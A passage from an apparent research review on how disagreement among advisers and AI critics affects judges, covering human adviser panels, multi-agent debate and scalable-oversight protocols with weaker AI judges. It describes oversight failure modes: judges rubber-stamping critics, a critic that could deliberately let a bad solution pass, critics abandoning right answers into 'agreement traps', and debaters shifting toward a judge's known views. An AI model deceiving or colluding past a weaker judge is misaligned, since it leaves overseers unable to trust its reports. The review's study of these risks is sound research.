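Solving this for the 3–2 splits gives a *w* of about 0.63 on reoffending, 0.67 on dating and 0.32 on income. By these estimates, judges who always gave in to a 3–2 majority would have been right in roughly two-thirds of these cases on reoffending and dating, instead of 45% and 38%. On income, they would have done worse. The estimates could easily be off by ten points or more, because each person contributed few cases and the formula treats the averages as describing one typical judge. They suggest that judges ignored some useful advice on reoffending and dating, perhaps because they were overloaded or thought a 3–2 vote meant less than it did.

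Tsuchiya and Baba didn't randomize the splits, so the split, the difficulty of the case and the quality of the majority's advice all change together.

### When agreement carries no information

A more recent experiment tested the effect of what judges see separately from the quality of the advice. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 judged each price three times, once from photographs, once from the car's specifications, and once from both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both, and half also saw the other two verdicts, which sometimes disagreed with each other.

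Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right.

| Partial verdicts | What people saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 25.0% |
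| Disagree | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagree | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing agreement made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the partial verdicts would be most useful when they conflicted, because people could take the conflict as a warning.

Visible agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 points, because the AI system was right more often than the participants. The same changes in behavior would lower accuracy if the system were right less than about 58% of the time.

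People could not have known that agreement was uninformative, because nobody told them and they never learned whether their answers were right. There is usually reason to trust verdicts a little more when they agree, but there was less reason here than with separate advisers, because both verdicts came from the same model.

People in the experiment who saw conflicting verdicts did no worse than those who saw only the overall one, which is some evidence against overload. But three verdicts are much less to deal with than five advisers, and the overall verdict showed people how the system had resolved the conflict, whereas a judge facing a 3–2 panel with no summary has to resolve it themselves.

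The results also show why it is risky to compare cases where advisers happen to split with cases where they agree. When people saw only the overall verdict, they rejected wrong advice 46.2% of the time on cars where the hidden partial verdicts disagreed and 37.5% of the time on cars where those verdicts agreed. Since people couldn't see the disagreement, something about the cars may have made some errors easier to spot. This evidence is weak, because the AI system was wrong on only eight cars of each kind. Tsuchiya and Baba's judges may likewise have resisted 3–2 majorities partly because of the cases themselves.

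### Second opinions and advisers that stay silent

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people saw an AI model's recommendation and a second opinion from either another person or another AI model. When the two always appeared together, people followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected right ones more often. The source of the second opinion made no difference. Tsuchiya and Baba's judges showed much the same pattern when one of three advisers dissented.

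When people could decide when to ask another person for a second opinion, overreliance sometimes fell without any increase in wrongly rejected advice. People may ask mainly when they are unsure, which is when another view is most likely to help. A judge could have similar control over a panel by starting with one adviser's answer and asking for the others only when that answer seems doubtful. But this wouldn't help a judge who is confidently wrong and never asks.

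*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) also tested an AI adviser that sometimes gives no advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. Some people received advice every time. Others saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions, chosen at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people changed their answer to match it.

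The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the adviser had sometimes been silent, compared with 38.2% if it had always spoken. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower if the adviser had sometimes been silent (68.1% compared with 73.4%), but this difference was not significant.

The self-rated experts also found the sometimes silent adviser less mentally demanding, rating the effort at 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 for the adviser that always spoke. The other participants rated both at 2.81. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that repeatedly weighing advice tires confident people until they stop listening. When self-rated experts' first answers were wrong, those with the constant adviser accepted its advice 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those with the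 sometimes silent adviser, acceptance did not fall. It was 60.6% early on and 67.2% later.

This suggests that the effort of dealing with advice can make people less willing to take it, but the measured link is small. The experts' acceptance was 15 percentage points higher, and Wolczynski and colleagues' analysis attributed only about 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 6.2) to lower effort. People also rated their effort after making all the decisions, so those who found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as less tiring.

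The constant adviser also disagreed with people more often. On the two decisions where the other adviser stayed silent, the constant adviser recommended a different good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues checked whether this explained the result, but the number of disagreements people had experienced did not predict whether they later accepted advice. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether people who are less tired are better at rejecting bad advice.

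A panel could similarly withhold its advice whenever it splits 3–2. If the advisers' errors are independent, the judge would do slightly worse this way than by always following the majority, as in the earlier calculation. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the judge's accuracy would instead rise from 74.4% to 76.3%, provided the judge is still right 64% of the time on the 3–2 cases. The judge would also have less to read. However, a minority of advisers may have noticed a serious danger, and Sasahara and colleagues recommend keeping such warnings visible even when the judge sees only a combined answer.

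### How to tell overload from weak information

An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing how much judges have to read without changing how reliable the majority is, and then doing the reverse.

Tsuchiya and Baba's method makes it practical to show different judges different splits on the same case, because they had 30 to 36 equally accurate advisers to choose from for each task. If 20 of 33 advisers are right about a particular defendant, researchers could select a panel of five that splits 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, with either side in the majority. The split would then no longer depend on the difficulty of the case.

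The researchers could then make the majority right 75% of the time at every split, much as Mishra and colleagues did with their cars. They would need to tell the judges this figure. Otherwise, a judge would be sensible to trust a 3–2 majority less than a larger one, but the result would look like confusion.

To vary how much the judges have to read, some would get all five explanations and others would get the vote count with one explanation from each side. Sasahara and colleagues propose comparing similar displays. One shows the vote with an estimate of its reliability, and another gives a single combined answer but lets the judge look at the whole panel. In another version, the 3–2 majority would be right only 57% of the time, and the judges would know this.

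| Comparison | Expected result if overload is the cause | Expected result if weak information is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Five explanations or two, after a 3–2 split | Judges do better with two | No difference |
| A 3–2 majority that is right 57% or 75% of the time, with five explanations | Little difference | Judges do better at 75% |
| 5–0 or 3–2, both right 75% of the time, with five explanations | Judges gain less from 3–2 | Judges gain equally |

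Both causes could be at work, in which case judges would do better with fewer explanations and also with a more reliable majority. It would be harder to interpret a finding that cutting explanations made no difference, because losing useful information in them might have offset the benefit of less reading.

The researchers should ask about confusion and effort after each case instead of once at the end. They could also test whether judges remember which reasons supported which answer, since an overloaded judge will probably start to mix them up. They should report how often judges switch answers separately from how often they hold out, because a display that only makes people more obedient will raise accuracy whenever the majority is usually right.

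Detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy between two displays would take roughly 90 judges per display, about three times as many as in each of Tsuchiya and Baba's groups. This assumes that each judge sees 20 panels that split 3–2 and that judges' underlying accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 5 points.

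## Experiments with AI models as judges

Researchers can test many more levels of disagreement with AI models than with people. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, compared 81 pairs of debater settings on the same 1,200 or so questions. But *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most had adopted one narrow design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others.

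Much of this work also studies multi-agent debate, in which several models argue, sometimes without a judge, to improve their own final answer rather than to support oversight. These experiments still show how accuracy changes when researchers increase or reduce disagreement.

### Telling debaters how much to disagree

The first experiments on intensity used GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, noticed that once the model had settled on an answer, asking it to reflect rarely changed that answer. So they had one copy of the model answer a question, required a second to disagree, and had a third judge. One question asks how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip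 around the larger circle adds a turn to the tempting answer of three. On 200 such questions, accuracy was 26% without debate and 37% with it.

Liang and colleagues varied how strongly their instructions told debaters to disagree when translating Chinese sentences whose literal translation is wrong, such as one that uses the words for "eat up" to mean "destroy" an enemy division. Good translations required some pressure to disagree, but the strongest instruction, that debaters "must disagree with each other on every point," did not produce the best ones. Liang and colleagues speculate that constant opposition turns a debate into a contest to win. The results fit an inverted U, but they come from one model and one set of 200 sentences, so the decline under the strongest instruction could be chance.

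More debaters also made the translations worse. Human raters gave them 3.69 out of 5 with two debaters, 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of the debates and found that debaters lost track of each other's points and the judge had difficulty extracting an answer. This resembles the overload that researchers suspect in people, but it happened because GPT-3.5 had trouble with long texts, which newer models handle much better.

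In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023) tested the same design on other questions, again with GPT-3.5. An "angel" answered, a "devil" opposed it, and a judge decided. On average, the devil's opposition made the final answers less accurate than the angel's first ones. They then told the devil "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" and varied X from 0 to 100. On 376 medical licensing questions, choosing a high X improved accuracy by about 15%. With X at 90, this system went from the worst they had tested on medical questions to the best.

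The pattern reversed on counterintuitive arithmetic, where more opposition worked better. That result is weak because the test had only 50 questions, each with two possible answers. Before Smit and colleagues adjusted the level of agreement, no system had scored above 56%, and guessing would give 50%.

The reversal makes sense if opposition corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Suppose it changes 20% of each. If 26 of 100 first answers are right, as on Liang and colleagues' arithmetic questions, opposition corrects about 15 and spoils about 5, a net gain of about 10. If 60 are right, roughly GPT-3.5's score on the medical questions, it corrects 8 and spoils 12, a net loss of 4. If this is what happened, the best level of opposition depends on how often the first answer is right, and it should fall as models improve on a given set of questions.

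The instruction may also have made the devil's objections better reflect the model's own assessment of each answer. A devil that may agree 90% of the time can object only to the answers it rates as doubtful, which makes each objection more informative. Smit and colleagues' results don't show how much of the benefit came from fewer objections and how much from better-chosen ones. Their best setting for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4 but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, so 90% shouldn't be assumed to work for other models.

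### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions for debaters. At level 1, the "troublemaker" reasons independently and is willing to disagree. At level 8, the "peacemaker" seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, served as debaters. They answered a question, read each other's answers and then answered again over several rounds.

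Accuracy was generally lowest when all the debaters were very agreeable. A debater with the right answer often gave it up to match the other. Many of the best results came from pairing an agreeable debater with a disagreeable one, which Yao and colleagues recommend.

The evidence for mixing is weak, however. When Qwen debated Llama on a test of common sense, the 81 combinations scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and the best was two troublemakers. When Qwen debated a copy of itself, all 45 combinations scored between 82.0% and 83.9%.

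Differences this small can arise by chance. Suppose one question in ten could go either way if the same debate ran twice. Each combination's score would then vary with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points. When the two models were the same, Yao and colleagues found a gap of about 2 points between the best and worst of 45 combinations, which is typical even if all the combinations were equally good. When the models were different, they found a gap of 3.1 points across 81 combinations, where chance alone would typically produce about 2.2. So the instructions probably mattered somewhat when the models were different, and may not have mattered at all when they were the same.

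Picking the best of dozens of settings and reporting its score on the same questions also makes that setting look better than it is. A fairer test would use half of the questions to choose the setting and the other half to score it. The largest gap between the best and worst settings, 5.9 points on a harder test of general knowledge, is less likely to be noise.

The debaters in these common-sense comparisons had no judge. Qwen answering alone scored 85.5%, higher than any pair of debaters. When Yao and colleagues added a judge, also Qwen, without adjusting the debaters' agreeableness, the score for Qwen against Llama rose from 81.0% to 86.5%. They also varied the judge's agreeableness across the eight levels, which hardly changed the results. They didn't report how agreeable debaters affect a judge, which is the question that matters most for oversight.

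Adding a judge also made extra debaters less useful. On the general knowledge test, adding a third copy of Qwen raised accuracy from 66.6% to 72.1% without a judge, but only from 71.1% to 72.8% with a judge.

### Hostile replies and unchanged answers

Telling models to disagree can change what they write without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three newer models discuss 50 opinion questions from international surveys. For each reply, a model received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction and reported how far it agreed with the message it was answering. Depending on the group, models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet their final answer matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons.

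Qian also secretly instructed one model in a pair to oppose the other's central point. The other model then reported disagreement in 76% of replies, up from 26% without the instruction. But it changed its answer only slightly more often, in 7.7% of cases compared with 6.4%, a difference of about four cases in 300.

A judge therefore can't infer from a heated transcript that the critics hold very different views, or from a friendly one that they have converged. An explicit concession is better evidence. When a model strongly agreed with an objection to its own position, it usually changed its answer too, though this happened fewer than 60 times in the two-model debates that Qian sampled.

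Opinion questions have no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether more intense debate would make a judge more accurate. Qian suspects that models with the same information gain little from each other, and suggests giving them different information or tools. That fits the hidden-profile experiments, where disagreement seemed to help mainly by bringing out more facts.

### When the judge can see everything

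In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate clearly outperformed direct answering only when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Results were mixed when the debaters' only advantage was greater capability, as on mathematics and logic questions. This is a problem for oversight, because a person checking an AI system's program can often see the whole program and still miss the bug.

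In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this harder case. A proposer solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A critic running on the same model then said whether it agreed and why. Because the critic was free to agree, its disagreement was sincere. Both sides could then reply to each other, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

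The experiments scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for the verdict "wrong" combines the share of wrong solutions that the judge caught with the share of solutions it called wrong that really were wrong. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong," so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that calls every solution right is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38.

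The table gives the scores from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their post about the same experiments, which adds mathematics problems.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defense | Solution and one critique | Critique and rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
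| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

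Judges scored as well after one critique as after a full debate with rebuttals, averaging 0.76 across the eight rows in both cases. On code and puzzles, where debate helped, they reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Once a critic names an input that breaks a program, the judge can test it, so further argument adds little.

This applies to judging finished solutions. Rebuttals could still matter in training, where the prospect of a reply may discourage a debater from lying.

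The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. Elasky and colleagues mainly compare debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution. On mathematics, that defense made every judge worse. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, 0.68 when it also saw the defense, and 0.75 with the full debate. For this judge, debate was better than consultancy but no better than the solution alone.

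### Is the judge checking or copying?

Debate helped on code and puzzles when, and only when, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Some critics fell short of this, even though every proposer in the experiment was more capable than its judge and every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them.

The judges in the two unsuccessful code pairings also checked less. Elasky and colleagues measured in what share of correct verdicts the judge had worked through the problem itself. For the gpt-oss judge, this fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Both pairings had a poor critic and a careless judge, so the experiment can't show which caused the failure.

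Even the successful judges may have contributed little. On code and puzzles, their final scores were within 3 points of the critic's. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since critics make more mistakes on harder problems. But according to the post, the judge's behavior "is likely just rubber stamping," even though the judge was instructed to check for itself.

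If so, a developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict directly, and a developer who doesn't trust it gets little protection from the judge. A commenter on the post objected for a related reason that this setup is a more elaborate grader rather than adversarial debate. A critic could deliberately let a bad solution pass by agreeing with it, whereas a debater that gets no reward for agreeing has a reason to object.

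Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. When the critics made errors, they mostly approved wrong solutions, whereas the bug-finding critics sometimes invented flaws.

### Narrowing a disagreement to its crux

Another way to reduce the judge's work is to have the critics settle as much of the dispute as they can. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues ask two critics to find the crux, the specific claim or step of reasoning that explains why their answers differ. The protocol works as follows:

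1. Each critic answers the question independently and gives its reasons.
2. If the answers differ, each critic reads the other's argument and identifies the crux.
3. Each reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. Each writes a new argument. If they still disagree, they repeat steps 2 to 4, up to five turns in total.
5. The judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

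If the Alaska adviser learns about expedited passports this way, it can switch to Bali, and the traveler gets one recommendation and the reason for it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the protocol on 620 very difficult questions in science and other subjects. They kept only questions on which the two critics had disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the critics. They compared the protocol with others, including debate, in which neither critic could change its answer, and separate cases, in which the critics never read each other's arguments.

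| Critics | Judge alone | Debate | Separate cases | Disagreement resolution | Better critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 52.2% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 46.3% | 54.6% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 49.2% | 57.0% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

On average, disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points. But debate was a very weak baseline here. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have been right 50% of the time, slightly more often than the judges who read the debates.

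Disagreement resolution has a smaller average advantage over separate cases, at 5 points, and all of it comes from the second pair of critics. With GPT-4o and Claude, judges did better when the critics never interacted. The gap was largest on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, where judges were right 57% of the time with separate cases and 38% with disagreement resolution. A judge who knew which critic was better and always followed it would also have been slightly more accurate on average.

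The critics reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, so the judge rarely had a disagreement to settle. Jiang and colleagues report that the judge accepted the critics' shared answer 605 times out of 607. The result therefore depends on which critic changes its answer. GPT-4o changed its answers especially often, with 50% of its decisions moving from wrong to right and 36% from right to wrong.

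The critics agreed on the wrong answer more than a third of the time. In each of these cases, one critic had started with the right answer and abandoned it. The judge could see the original disagreement in the transcript but followed the consensus. Jiang and colleagues call such cases "agreement traps" and warn that they could lead people to rely too much on AI systems. They also assume that the critics are generally honest, although debate is supposed to work without that assumption.

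The protocol helped the weakest judges most. With GPT-4o and Claude as critics, the weakest judge on each test scored 6.3 points higher with the protocol than with debate, while stronger judges scored about 3 points lower. Stronger judges may be able to learn from the critics' disagreement, while weak judges do better when the critics resolve it.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

Debate protocols often assign a critic to a position it would not have chosen. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied how this affects the argument. They asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions, repeated and reworded each one, and kept the 145 on which every model answered consistently, treating those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as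 the judge, and argued both for and against their own answers.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, which is encouraging for debate if models' beliefs are usually true. But another model that compared individual arguments preferred the ones that went against the debater's beliefs, and rated them as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. So a model assigned to argue against its beliefs can still argue vigorously, even if it wins less often.

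The judge's own beliefs may explain part of this contradiction. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. The debaters also shared some beliefs, such as putting obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the judge held similar beliefs, debaters who argued for their own beliefs were often defending a position it already favored.

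Carro and colleagues also let models choose a side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them, and the models often switched to the judge's side. Critics who know what the judge believes may therefore not argue for their real views, even when they can choose their own positions. Overseers who want to hear critics' real disagreements should keep their own opinions out of the instructions.

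### Where AI judges can replace people

These experiments are direct evidence for settings where the judge is an AI model. Developers already use models to grade answers during training, and it matters to them that one critique may work as well as a full debate, or that a judge may stop checking once a critic appears.

The experiments can also show how critics behave before anyone judges them. Two models that give up right answers to agree will produce the same misleading transcript whether the judge is a person or a model. Researchers can use cheap AI runs to measure how often critics concede, invent flaws or repeat themselves at each level of intensity, and save human judges for the protocols that look worth testing.

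People may not respond to a transcript as models do. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, human judges became more accurate after debates, while several weaker AI models became less accurate. An AI judge may have learned the answer in training, and one from the same family as the critic may miss the same errors. It can also read five long explanations without getting tired, so extra arguments may stop helping it at a very different point than they stop helping a person. It also doesn't face the personal consequences of publicly changing its mind.

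AI judges also have biases. When debaters in the 2025 experiment took turns, the judge favored the second speaker in all but one pairing of models. Elasky and colleagues placed the critic's message after the proposer's, so some of the critic's influence could come from speaking last. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 as judge preferred a GPT-4 debater to a GPT-3.5 one by 136 to 52 when the GPT-4 debater spoke second, and by 120 to 77 when it spoke first. Liang and colleagues interpret this as favoritism toward the judge's own model, though the judge may have preferred GPT-4's translations because they were better.

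Researchers could test whether a model can stand in for human judges by giving both the same transcripts at low, moderate and high intensity of disagreement. If accuracy rises and falls at the same points for both, the model could help estimate human accuracy at the levels in between. The test would have to include the highest intensity, because people and models could improve equally from low to moderate and still differ in whether further disagreement makes them less accurate.
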